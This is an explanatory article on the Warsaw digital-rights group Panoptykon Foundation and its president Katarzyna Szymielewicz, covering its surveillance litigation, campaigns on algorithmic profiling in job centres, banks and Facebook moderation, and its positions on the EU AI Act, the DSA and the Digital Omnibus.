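# The Panoptykon Foundation and Katarzyna Szymielewicz: advocacy on the AI Act, recommender systems and algorithmic accountability

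## What is the Panoptykon Foundation, and who leads it?

The Panoptykon Foundation (Fundacja Panoptykon) is a non-governmental organisation in Warsaw that defends human rights against surveillance by states and companies. Its first campaigns concerned Polish public bodies. It now also works at EU level on artificial intelligence and social media platforms. Its president, the lawyer Katarzyna Szymielewicz, leads its EU work.

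Szymielewicz founded the organisation with Małgorzata Szumańska, Piotr Drobek and Krystian Legierski. It was registered on 17 April 2009, according to its entry in the company database Compabase, *Fundacja Panoptykon* (2026). UODO, Poland's data protection authority, describes the founders as young lawyers who objected to treating new technology as a universal remedy for social problems. In the first year they had no funding and relied on volunteers.

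The name refers to the Panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century. A guard in a central tower can see every cell, but the inmates cannot see the guard. Since they never know whether anyone is watching, they start to police themselves. The French philosopher Michel Foucault later extended the idea to society at large, and the foundation chose the name as a warning.

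Panoptykon's first campaign was about bus and tram tickets in Warsaw, where the transport authority had begun to require personal data from people who wanted a long-term travel card. The foundation asked for an anonymous alternative. City councillors drafted a proposal with help from its lawyers, but it never came to a vote. Panoptykon was also part of a coalition against a planned government register of forbidden websites. The coalition's representatives met Prime Minister Donald Tusk in February 2010, and the government dropped the plan.

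### Leadership

The Panoptykon Foundation's undated *Our team* page lists ten staff. Szymielewicz is president and directs strategy and advocacy. Szumańska, the other founder still on the staff, is vice-president and manages printed publications and fundraising projects. Anna Obem is managing director, chief financial officer and a board member.

Two specialists do much of the legal work. Dorota Głowacka handles test cases and advocacy on the regulation of large technology companies. She previously ran a media freedom project at the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, another Warsaw organisation. Wojciech Klicki follows Polish legislation, mainly on surveillance by the police and secret services, and leads court cases in that field. Outside experts provide skills that the staff of ten lacks. One, Piotr Sapieżyński of Northeastern University in Boston, audits automated decision-making systems.

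The team page's list of board members may be out of date. In April 2026 the board had three members, Szymielewicz, Obem and Klicki, and Szumańska was not among them. In May 2026 the head of the data protection authority appointed Klicki to a panel of outside experts, according to UODO's *w sprawie określenia składu Społecznego Zespołu Ekspertów* (2026). The panel also includes Paweł Litwiński, a lawyer who supports Panoptykon in court.

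Szymielewicz has degrees in law from the University of Warsaw and in development studies from SOAS in London. Before turning to activism, she worked in commercial law as an associate at the international firm Clifford Chance from 2005 to 2009, specialising in data protection and other regulatory matters, according to Privacy Conference 2018's *Katarzyna Szymielewicz*. From 2012 to 2020 she was vice-president of European Digital Rights (EDRi), the European network of digital rights organisations to which Panoptykon belongs. The network remains important to the foundation's work because Panoptykon has made many of its demands on EU law in joint letters. In *No change has happened, absolutely none*, a 2024 interview, the journalist Henning introduced her as both president of Panoptykon and head of its European advocacy.

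She has also advised the governments whose policies she criticises. She sat on a civic advisory board to Poland's digital minister from 2011 to 2016, and in January 2024 she joined the Council for Digital Affairs, which advises the Polish government. Profiles by UODO and by the data protection conference CPDP, in *Katarzyna Szymielewicz*, list her as a member, but neither shows whether she was still on the council in late 2026. Głowacka has a similar role on the programme board of IGF Poland, an internet governance forum, alongside officials and company representatives.

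Both profiles of Szymielewicz call Panoptykon the only organisation in Poland that deals with human rights and new technologies, though the profile by UODO, the data protection authority, adds the qualifier "comprehensively". The wording is so similar that it probably comes from the foundation itself. The claim is too strong, because the Helsinki Foundation has worked on the same questions and took part in Panoptykon's most important surveillance case. UODO's *Awards for data protection activities presented* (2025) lists Szymielewicz, Panoptykon and the Helsinki Foundation among the winners of the Michał Serzycki Award presented in 2025.

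### Money and independence

The Panoptykon Foundation publishes its accounts broken down by funder. In 2023, the latest year on its English-language funding page, its income was PLN 2.45 million (roughly €540,000), up from PLN 1.01 million in 2018. It spent PLN 2.27 million in 2023.

| Source of income, 2023 | PLN | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Civitates, a fund for democracy | 746,845 | 30.5% |
| Sigrid Rausing Trust | 438,290 | 17.9% |
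| Active Citizens – National Fund (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) | 277,416 | 11.3% |
| Open Society | 264,909 | 10.8% |
| European AI & Society Fund | 260,661 | 10.7% |
| Individuals, including tax allocations | 199,786 | 8.2% |
| European Digital Rights | 82,425 | 3.4% |
| Stefan Batory Foundation | 65,000 | 2.7% |
| Companies, including Samsung Poland | 23,818 | 1.0% |
| Interest, currency gains and other income | 87,397 | 3.6% |

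The foundation depended very little on corporate money in 2023, though it had depended on it more in earlier years. Google's Polish subsidiary paid Panoptykon about PLN 110,000 between 2016 and 2019, mostly to train journalists, and provided almost 9% of its income in 2016. The funders listed for 2020 to 2023 include Samsung but not Google. Samsung's 2023 payment of PLN 11,101 went to research on AI, a field in which it has commercial interests. The Polish state is not among the 2023 funders either, although the culture ministry gave PLN 90,000 in 2015.

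The foundation says it accepts money only where this does not limit its independence. In *Before you donate*, it also reserves the right to return a donation it suspects is an attempt at influence. The accounts support its claim of independence from technology companies and the Polish government, but they also show that it depends heavily on grant-makers. About 41% of its 2023 income came through the Network of European Foundations, which hosts both Civitates and the European AI & Society Fund. Adding the Sigrid Rausing Trust, the Active Citizens fund and Open Society brings the figure to 81%.

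Some of these grants pay for specific campaigns. Civitates gave PLN 137,457 for a task force on recommender systems, the software that selects and orders what a platform's users see. European Digital Rights paid for work on AI and platform regulation. Funders therefore help decide which subjects the foundation can afford to pursue, though these grants don't show that funders write its positions. The foundation has become less dependent on any one donor. The Open Society network supplied 43% of its income in 2016 and 11% in 2023.

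### How Panoptykon works: the case of state surveillance

*Interview with Katarzyna Szymielewicz from Panoptykon*, published by the European AI Fund, one of the foundation's funders, lists the foundation's methods as monitoring legislation, legal action, media work and education. Research should be added, since the foundation's accounts show grants for it in most years. The foundation uses all of these methods in its work on the police and secret services.

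The Panoptykon Foundation's monitoring involves reading bills while they can still be changed. One long dispute concerns data retention, the duty of telecoms companies to store records of their customers' communications so that the authorities can request them later. These records show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what was said. In February 2023 the government declared that a new law on electronic communications would not extend this duty. On its *Publications* page, the foundation counts this as a success for its advocacy, but adds that the existing retention rules, which it considers unlawful, did not change.

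The foundation does research to gather facts for such disputes, because secret services disclose little voluntarily about how they use their powers. In 2015 and 2016 it ran a project called "Surveillance state", with European grant money, on how public institutions use surveillance in practice. It also sends freedom-of-information requests to public bodies and goes to court over access to public information.

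The foundation's lawyers turned to the courts where lobbying had failed. Activists from Panoptykon and the Helsinki Foundation, together with a human rights lawyer, brought a case against Poland before the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. On 28 May 2024 the court ruled in their favour, in *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland*. It found that three parts of Polish law violate the right to privacy:

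- "operational control", under which the police and secret services covertly monitor a person's communications;
- the retention of communications data;
- secret surveillance under the Anti-Terrorism Act.

The applicants could not prove that anyone had monitored them, since people under secret surveillance seldom learn of it. The court accepted the case anyway, reasoning that the mere existence of laws allowing such surveillance interferes with privacy. The ruling therefore concerned Poland's whole surveillance system rather than a particular wiretap.

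A judgment from the European Court of Human Rights obliges a state to fix its law, but the court cannot write the new law. The applicants called for changes without delay. Almost two years later, on 7 April 2026, Poland's Ombudsman, Marcin Wiącek, was still asking the government to consider amending the Code of Criminal Procedure, the electronic communications law and the acts that govern the police, the Border Guard and several secret services. The reply from Siemoniak (2026), the government's coordinator of the secret services, is dated 7 July.

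The foundation also educates the public through guides, articles and a podcast, *Panoptykon 4.0*, which Szymielewicz has hosted since 2019. The foundation's *Czy Palantir może szpiegować polskie wojsko* ("Can Palantir spy on the Polish army"), from 5 November 2026, discusses a letter of intent between the defence ministry and Palantir, an American data analysis company. The letter concerns Maven, a system that combines battlefield data to shorten the time between detecting a target and deciding to strike it. Poland's Internal Security Agency had told the broadcaster TVN24 that it had neither produced nor received any security assessment of the company or the system since December 2023. The digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, had asked for an audit before any contract.

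Panoptykon bases its argument for an audit on the use of Pegasus, the phone spyware that Polish services began to use in 2017. A parliamentary inquiry presented its main findings on 12 October 2026. According to the foundation's summary, Poland never fully controlled the system, data left the country, and the Israeli manufacturer, NSO Group, could have gained access to it. The inquiry did not establish whether NSO did so. The services knew of the weakness and ignored it.

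The comparison is a reason to check Palantir's system, but it cannot show that the system has the same flaw. Louis Mosley, a senior Palantir representative, has guaranteed that the customer keeps control, and an audit would test that. The foundation's other objection would apply even if the audit found no problems. It expects the army to become so dependent on one supplier that leaving would soon be too expensive, while a Polish or European alternative would have less chance to develop.

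### The two EU laws

The foundation's programme extends beyond state surveillance. A profile by Ashoka, an international network of social entrepreneurs to which Szymielewicz belongs, also lists the power of large technology companies and biased AI, which Panoptykon sees as a smokescreen for unpopular business and political decisions. Both concerns involve profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A bank profiles a loan applicant when its software estimates the chance of default, and a video platform profiles a viewer when it predicts what will keep that person watching. Most of Panoptykon's European advocacy concerns the two EU regulations that deal with these practices.

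The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans certain practices, including social scoring and, with some exceptions, software that infers emotions at work or in schools. The next tier, high-risk systems, includes those used for hiring, credit scoring and border control, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check data quality, keep documentation and make human oversight possible, though EU lawmakers have postponed the start of these duties. Lighter rules require that people be able to learn that they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. Most other systems, such as spam filters, carry only a general duty on staff training and AI literacy. General-purpose models, which can serve many purposes, have separate rules.

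Two details of the AI Act matter for Panoptykon. A provider can sometimes argue that a system in a listed field poses too little danger to count as high-risk, but not if the system profiles people. The Act also does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it offers little help with a purchase like Maven.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms. Every platform that uses a recommender system must explain its main parameters in its terms and conditions. The strictest rules apply to very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. They must take measures against those risks, pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers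 access to data. They must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. The European Commission supervises compliance with these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The DSA applies directly in every member state, but each country needs a national authority with the power to enforce it against smaller platforms and handle users' complaints. ngo.pl's *Co warto wiedzieć o DSA?* (2026), a briefing from 5 January, warned that without an implementing law Polish users lacked the tools to defend their rights against large platforms. Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, vetoed the implementing law, citing the risk of official interference in online content and too little court oversight. The Batory Foundation's *Argumenty 76* (2026) drew on Panoptykon's analysis to reply that the text of the law did not fully support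 most of these fears. Batory is one of Panoptykon's funders, so the two are not wholly independent.

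## What does Panoptykon mean by algorithmic accountability?

Algorithmic accountability means that those who use automated systems must disclose them, give reasons for their decisions and answer for harm. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, where Szymielewicz is a senior adviser, lists it first among the subjects she works on.

Panoptykon asks much the same of any institution that makes automated decisions about people. The institution should disclose that it uses a system and what the system takes into account, give people reasons for the result, and offer them an effective way to appeal. The foundation has made these demands of Poland's job centres and banks, and of Facebook.

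### Job centres

In May 2014 the Polish labour ministry introduced a scoring system that determined what help unemployed people could get, according to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*. Until then, clerks had given priority to groups that the law treated as vulnerable, such as single parents and the long-term unemployed. Critics called the earlier system opaque and uneven between regions, and said that clerks favoured more skilled applicants. Supporters of the scoring system presented computer profiling as the solution, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a 2020 study.

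Each unemployed person answered a questionnaire. The software scored personal characteristics and attitudes to work, which together made up the person's "employment potential", and assigned one of three profiles. The profile determined what the job centre could offer, such as job placement, vocational training or an apprenticeship. The software put about a third of the unemployed in the profile for people with the least potential. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, drawing on Panoptykon's research, reports that they lost access to most programmes and had no right of appeal.

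Panoptykon published that research in October 2015. The foundation's *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2016) summarises its two main objections, which were that the system was not transparent and that it discriminated. The software used facts such as disability and place of residence. This isn't discriminatory in itself, since the old system had also sorted people by their circumstances. But the old rules gave disadvantaged people priority for help, whereas under the new ones a disadvantage could contribute to a score that shut them out.

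Outsiders struggled to check either objection because the ministry kept the scoring rules hidden. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska re-examined the model in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?") and warned that restricted access often prevents anyone from knowing whether such models use reliable data or apply statistics correctly. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) traced where the software departed from the law it was supposed to carry out, and the behind-the-scenes decisions that went into the algorithm, in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*.

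Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, set the rules for collecting the data. The government then abandoned the scheme. The tribunal's objection was narrower than Panoptykon's and left open whether the scoring was discriminatory. Panoptykon's report *Profiling the unemployed*, led by Jędrzej Niklas, argues that some decisions should not be automated at all, and that officials should consider the rule of law and the consequences for human rights before they start automating.

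### Banks

Until 2019, a Polish bank could refuse a loan without telling the customer whether the problem was income, the type of employment contract or an old unpaid bill. Since May 2019, Article 70a of the Banking Act has given applicants the right to a written explanation of the factors, including personal data, that affected the bank's assessment of their creditworthiness.

The right is broader than its counterpart in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR's special rules on automated decisions cover only those that involve no human and have legal or similarly serious effects. The Panoptykon Foundation points out that in Poland a customer can ask for an explanation whether or not the bank automated the decision, and whatever the outcome. A bank therefore cannot avoid the duty by having an employee approve the computer's result. AlgorithmWatch,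 a German organisation that studies automated decisions, agrees that the Polish rule goes further than the GDPR, though only "slightly".

Panoptykon says in *Poland* (2019), an article published by EDRi, that it proposed the amendment and fought for it. The banks also lobbied successfully. The digital ministry's first draft would have limited them to a closed list of data when they assessed customers automatically, but according to the legal news service Mondaq, the final law lets them choose their data freely, except for sensitive categories protected by the GDPR, such as health. In exchange, customers can ask for the grounds of an automated decision and have a human reconsider it.

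Panoptykon therefore won explanations and a form of appeal for applicants, but banks still decide which factors to consider. Article 70a refers to the factors behind an assessment but not to their weight, so an applicant who learns that income, account age and a late payment all played a part still may not know which to fix.

### Facebook

The Civil Society Drug Policy Initiative (SIN) is a Polish group that teaches people about drugs and tries to reduce the harm to those who use them. It works in clubs, at music festivals and online. In 2018 Facebook removed one of SIN's groups and then its main page, which had 16,000 followers, for violating "Community Standards". In January 2019 it also removed a SIN account on Instagram. Facebook never told SIN which posts had broken which rule, and SIN's attempts to appeal through the platform failed.

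SIN sued in Warsaw on 7 May 2019. Panoptykon supported the case, and the law firm Wardyński & Partners took it on without a fee. Since no Polish statute dealt with such removals, the lawyers relied on the Civil Code's protection of "personal rights", which organisations have as well as individuals. They claimed that Facebook had violated SIN's freedom of speech and damaged its reputation by implying that its work was harmful. SIN had accepted Facebook's terms of service, but the lawyers argued that consent means little when a user has no real alternative, and that terms permitting arbitrary censorship are void.

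In June 2019 the court ordered Facebook to leave SIN's remaining pages alone during the trial and to preserve the deleted ones. The case then stalled when Facebook refused to accept the claim because nobody on its litigation team in Ireland spoke Polish, although Facebook had some 20 million users in Poland. The court made SIN pay PLN 8,841.56 (about €2,000) for a translation, and Panoptykon raised the money from donors in less than five days. The first hearing took place in February 2023, almost four years after SIN filed its claim, according to the timeline in Panoptykon's *SIN vs Facebook case*.

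SIN won its case on 13 March 2024, when the court held that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had infringed SIN's freedom of expression, its reputation and its sense of certainty and safety, as Wardyński & Partners' *Civil Society Drug Policy Initiative (SIN) v Meta* reports. It ordered Meta to restore the pages and apologise publicly. The judges objected to Meta removing the content without warning, reasons or a real opportunity to appeal. The ruling therefore doesn't stop platforms from taking down harmful posts, and Panoptykon doesn't want to stop them either. It asks platforms to identify the offending post and the rule it broke, and not to delete a whole page over a single post.

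Głowacka, who handles the case at Panoptykon, considered the finding that Polish users can sue in Poland just as important. Meta's terms require disputes to be heard in Ireland, but the court gave three reasons for hearing the case in Poland: Meta had introduced that clause after removing SIN's pages, EU law allows such claims to be brought where the harm occurred, and the clause was unfair to users who lack the means to sue abroad.

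Meta appealed on both jurisdiction and substance. Panoptykon complained in EDRi's *Six years in court fighting against arbitrary censorship* (2025) that the pages were still offline more than a year after the judgment. The Digital Freedom Fund, which gave €65,650 towards the litigation, still listed the appeal as pending in June 2026 on its case page, *Facebook's private censorship*.

The DSA now requires platforms to give reasons for removals and to handle complaints, so a user in SIN's position has firmer law to rely on. Panoptykon says that Meta still sends people generic justifications, but it bases this on messages from blocked users, who are not a representative sample. A lawsuit that has run for more than seven years is too slow and expensive a remedy for most people, as Panoptykon acknowledges. In June 2026, Standerski (2026), a state secretary at the digital ministry, told parliament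 that work on new legislation was continuing.

### Is the black box a choice?

Institutions that refuse to explain a decision often say the system is a "black box", too complex for anyone to follow. *Black Boxed Politics* (Foryciarz, Leufer and Szymielewicz, 2020) argues that this is usually an excuse. Some opacity is technical, as in neural networks, whose calculations no human can retrace in detail, but often the owner keeps the system secret.

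Their main example of secrecy is iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project to build an AI lie detector for border checks. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, asked for documents including its ethics assessment. The authorities refused, saying the ethics report and the public relations strategy were "commercial information". Nobody had given a technical reason why outsiders couldn't inspect the software.

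On technical opacity, Foryciarz and her co-authors argue that a system's owner should choose a model people can read where one would do the job. Many of the systems that became notorious for bias used simple, readable methods such as logistic regression or decision trees. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who disputes the common belief that opaque models are more accurate. An owner who still prefers a neural network can disclose its type, its training data, stress test results and explanations of sample decisions.

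Most important, the owner can disclose the human choices behind the system. An algorithm in American hospitals was meant to find patients who needed extra care. Its designers had it predict each patient's future costs, assuming that sicker people cost more. But hospitals spend less on Black patients, so the algorithm favoured healthier white patients over Black patients with greater needs. Anyone who knows what the designers chose to predict can see this mistake without understanding the model's internal calculations.

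The lawyer Ignacio Cofone makes a similar argument in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, using another medical case. An American insurer's subsidiary used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. Managers told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the prediction, and patients lost coverage for care that their doctors considered necessary. Management chose that target, and the company could easily have explained it.

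United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* argues instead that modern AI really is opaque, because the reasoning of deep learning models "cannot be meaningfully translated into human terms". Foryciarz and her co-authors partly accept this. They write that explaining a single output of a neural network is often difficult, and that such explanations usually approximate what the model did. But they argue that difficulty in explaining one decision does not excuse an owner from all explanation.

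That reply works well for public oversight, but less well for an individual. A rejected loan applicant wants to know why the bank turned her down, and a description of the training data won't tell her. An approximate explanation might even mislead her. Rudin, whose paper the essay lists among its inspirations, urges people to stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. If people are to have a right to reasons, Rudin's stricter position seems better for credit scoring or allocating benefits, where interpretable models exist.

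It is much harder to apply to large language models, because no simple substitute is adequate. In 2020 Foryciarz and her co-authors could still describe AI as "nothing more than advanced statistical models", and most of their examples were scoring systems. By 2023 Szymielewicz was warning that the police could use language models to merge records on citizens from previously incompatible databases. She told the European AI Fund that abuses inside such systems would be "extremely difficult to detect and prevent", and concluded that the law should require transparency and oversight before the police adopt the technology.

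Trade secrets raise a different problem, since a company may have a legitimate interest in protecting its software from competitors. Foryciarz and her co-authors endorse a Council of Europe recommendation that public authorities should not buy an AI system if the supplier's insistence on confidentiality would prevent a public human rights assessment. They are too quick to dismiss the worry that people will game a system once they understand it. They say this often shows bad design, but spammers would exploit the full details of even a good filter.

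For private companies, the courts have moved some way towards Panoptykon's position. UODO's *Najważniejsze wyroki TSUE w kwestii prywatności w 2025 r*, a review of the EU Court of Justice's main privacy rulings of 2025, describes a ruling on automated credit decisions. The court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

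### The three layers of a digital profile

An explanation is of limited use to people who don't know what data the decision used. Szymielewicz's second general argument concerns this data. Quartz's *Your digital identity has three layers* sets out her model of an online profile:

| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| What people share | posts, likes, search queries, uploaded photos |
| What their behaviour reveals | location, typing speed, time spent reading, which phones spend the night in the same home |
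| What algorithms infer | illnesses, addictions, intelligence, an approaching separation |

Szymielewicz argues that people control only the data they share, while advertisers, banks and employers care most about what is inferred about them. These inferences rest on statistical correlations with other users, so they can be wrong about an unusual person even when they work well on average. A company has little reason to correct such an error, because one bad guess among millions does it almost no harm.

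The division is less strict than it looks, because the same article advises readers to block tracking scripts and deny apps access to their location, which limits what companies can observe. It also suggests that companies should ask people about themselves instead of guessing. That remedy would suit advertising better than lending, where applicants have an obvious reason to present themselves favourably. But the central point about inferences still holds, since companies can profile someone who shares very little by comparing them with others.

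The GDPR gives people a right to see their data, and Szymielewicz argues that this includes the inferences companies draw from it. A company may keep its code secret, but not the personal data that the code generates. According to the summary of her 2019 talk at the Berlin conference re:publica, she found full access "nearly impossible" in practice because companies treat the results of their analysis as business secrets. The Internet Health Report notes that Panoptykon filed a complaint in January 2019 accusing Google of failing to give users access to data about them.

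A later Austrian case supports both her reading of the law and her pessimism about enforcing it. In December 2025 Austria's Supreme Court ordered Meta to give the privacy campaigner Max Schrems all the personal data it held on him, including its sources, its recipients and the reasons for using it. His organisation, noyb, said the court had rejected all of Meta's trade-secret arguments. The case had taken 11 years, according to AFP's *Austria rules against Meta in marathon online privacy case* (2025).

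People also have limited control over the data they share, because a company can find new uses for it. In 2024 X, formerly Twitter, began training its AI system Grok on its European users' public posts without asking for their consent. On 12 August noyb filed complaints in nine countries, including one in Poland with Panoptykon's support. The Panoptykon Foundation (2024) put the number of people affected at more than 60 million and objected that X had not even informed them.

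By then, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead regulator for X in the EU, had taken the company to the High Court in Dublin. X had already agreed on 8 August to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). X made that commitment permanent on 4 September, and the court closed the case.

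The complaints therefore cannot have caused the suspension, though they may have added to the pressure for a permanent one. They also raised the question of whether X had broken the law, which the court never decided because the case was settled. The Data Protection Commission (2024) instead asked the EU's joint board of data protection authorities how the GDPR applies to training AI models, partly to help it deal with the complaints it had received.

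## What did Panoptykon ask of the AI Act, and what became of its demands?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its version in December 2022, and the European Parliament agreed its own in June 2023. The two institutions then negotiated in closed meetings called trilogues. They reached a deal in December 2023 and adopted the regulation in 2024.

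The fullest account of Panoptykon's position during the trilogues is Filip Konopczyński's *One Act to Rule Them All* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), which the foundation lists among its own publications. Konopczyński considered Parliament's version a clear improvement but feared that governments and large technology companies would weaken it. Large coalitions made many of the same demands in joint letters. EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people’s rights* announced one such statement, by 150 organisations, in July 2023.

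### The demands and the final text

**Biometric surveillance.** Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, for example by their face or gait. The 150 organisations wanted a ban on its use in publicly accessible spaces "by all actors, without exception", for both live footage and recordings, according to Access Now's *Civil society statement on fundamental rights in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. Konopczyński called for a total ban on live identification. He argued that even minor exceptions could lead governments to buy such systems "just in case", and particularly feared their use against migrants and political dissenters.

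The final Act bans only live identification for law enforcement, with exceptions. The police may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in serious crimes. A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, and the country must first pass a law that allows it. Searching recorded footage counts as high-risk but remains legal. These safeguards limit when the police may switch a system on, but Konopczyński's main worry remains, because a police force must have the system before it can use any of the exceptions.

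A **fundamental rights impact assessment** examines how a system may affect people's rights before it is used. The Commission's proposal did not require these assessments. Parliament added the requirement, which Konopczyński credits to campaigns by organisations in the EDRi network. In September 2023 more than sixty organisations, including EDRi and Amnesty International, pressed the negotiators to make the assessments mandatory (Agence Europe, *‘AI Act’, some sixty organisations call for mandatory impact assessments*).

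The final Act requires assessments from public bodies, from private companies that provide public services, and from companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Most private employers don't have to carry one out, even though hiring is a high-risk use. In a joint statement published by AlgorithmWatch (2024), civil society organisations claimed the requirement as a success but doubted how meaningful the assessments would be. The doubt is reasonable, since users of a system carry out the assessment themselves and only have to notify the supervisor of the results. The organisations also objected that police and migration authorities would register their systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see.

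Konopczyński doubted that people would be able to complain effectively, especially about public bodies, and wanted civil society organisations to be able to represent them. He also thought the proposed right to an explanation was too narrow, because it covered only high-risk systems while AI was spreading to ordinary products and services.

The final Act lets any person or organisation complain to the national supervisor. Lawmakers also added the Act to the list of EU laws that approved organisations can enforce through collective consumer lawsuits. The right to an explanation remained limited to decisions that rest on a listed high-risk system and seriously affect someone. Whoever made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In Poland, bank customers already had a broader right, which also covers decisions made by humans. Some limit makes sense,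 since few people need a spam filter's decisions explained, but this one makes a person's right to an explanation depend on whether the system counts as high-risk.

Panoptykon asked that developers not be allowed to exempt their own systems from the high-risk category. The Commission's original proposal treated every system in a listed field as high-risk. The Council added a condition about how significant the risk was, and Parliament accepted a similar one. Konopczyński objected that developers would police themselves, and that supervisors would have little time to stop a wrongly classified system before it reached the market.

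The final Act allows a provider to exempt a system that does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves work that a human has already completed;
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions;
- prepares material for a human assessment.

Systems that profile people can't be exempted, and they account for many of the most worrying cases. But the provider applies these tests itself and only has to document its reasoning and register the system, without waiting for a supervisor's approval. Access Now's *What's not in the EU AI Act deal* criticised the criteria as broad enough to let developers escape their obligations.

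Parliament wanted to class the recommender systems of very large online platforms as high-risk, along with AI used in electoral campaigns. Konopczyński counted this among Parliament's improvements. The final Act lists systems meant to influence voters but not recommender systems, so the DSA remained the main EU law on feeds. The DSA already required the largest platforms to assess the risks of their feeds, and the two laws would have overlapped, but high-risk status would still have added the AI Act's duties on data, documentation and human oversight.

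### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In November 2025, the Commission proposed to postpone most of the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under its Digital Omnibus on AI, the duties would apply to listed uses six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and to regulated products twelve months after. Without a confirmation, they would apply on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

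The Polish government asked for comments. Panoptykon objected that the movable date would create uncertainty for supervisors, businesses and users, and make it harder for them to plan, according to gov.pl's *Tabela uwag*, a table of the replies. Business groups made the same criticism but wanted longer delays:

| Organisation | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| Panoptykon | No extra time; it objected to the uncertainty |
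| Meta | One fixed date for all high-risk systems, six months after the standards are ready and not before August 2027; a pause for the whole Act |
| Polish Chamber of Commerce | One fixed date for all high-risk systems; a pause for the whole Act |
| AI Chamber, an industry group | An unconditional two-year delay of everything not yet in force |
| POLMED, for makers of medical devices | A delay until at least August 2029 for their products |
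| Cyfrowa Polska, a digital industry association | Fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028 |

The main argument for postponement was that the technical standards were missing. A company that follows the EU's harmonised standards can presume that its system meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. Meta and the Polish Chamber of Commerce didn't expect these standards before the end of 2026. POLMED added that nobody yet knew which bodies would certify AI in medical devices, and warned that many products could disappear from the market.

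This is a good reason to delay technical requirements, such as those on data quality, but a much weaker one for delaying simpler duties. An employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell job applicants that an AI system is helping to assess them.

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Cyfrowa Polska had asked for these dates. They remove the uncertainty Panoptykon had criticised, but they are the latest dates in the Commission's proposal. People applying for jobs or loans have to wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

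Panoptykon's second comment concerned Article 77, which gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights access to the documentation of high-risk systems. The Commission wanted these bodies to request documents through the national AI supervisor. Panoptykon warned that this would slow down and obstruct the work of bodies such as the labour inspectorate, the children's ombudsman and the data protection authority. Companies would gain a single point of contact, but rights bodies would have to wait for another office to handle their requests. However they obtain documents, these bodies now have some influence over the supervisor, because Polish law lets them have it open an inspection or a formal proceeding.

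The Commission also proposed ending the registration duty for providers that exempt their own systems. According to an unsigned comment in the government's table, supervisors would then learn of such systems only after a complaint or an incident. The employers' confederation Lewiatan and the American Chamber of Commerce in Poland welcomed the change, saying it would cut bureaucracy. The Council and Parliament kept the duty in the final text.

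### The companion proposal on data law

The Commission published a second proposal, to change the GDPR and other data laws, alongside the first. Panoptykon mainly complained that the Commission had published no evidence for it. The foundation told the Polish government that there was no assessment of the effect on fundamental rights and no data showing that the existing rules harmed responsible companies. Its comments are in a separate table on gov.pl, also titled *Tabela uwag*.

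Two of the proposed changes directly affect AI. One would treat data as personal only if the company holding it could identify the person. Panoptykon objected that outsiders can't see whether a company is able to do this, so neither the people concerned nor the regulators could tell whether the GDPR applied.

The other would let companies use sensitive data, such as medical test results, to develop and run AI systems without explicit consent. Panoptykon read this to mean that a company would only have to show that it had not collected the data on purpose and that removing it would take disproportionate effort. The foundation feared that companies would choose AI to process sensitive data because the rules would be looser than for an ordinary database.

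Panoptykon was right to ask for evidence before lawmakers changed such basic rules, but its own comment also made claims without figures, such as that most small companies wanted templates, guidance and consistent enforcement rather than new exceptions. Business groups that replied to the same consultation, including AI Chamber, supported the Commission's direction and wanted it to go further.

### Poland's supervisor

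Each member state had to designate its AI supervisor by August 2025. Poland did so almost a year late, through an act of 3 July 2026 that created KRiBSI, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence. According to the official text, Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), most of the act took effect on 11 August, and the rules on inspections, complaints and fines followed in late October.

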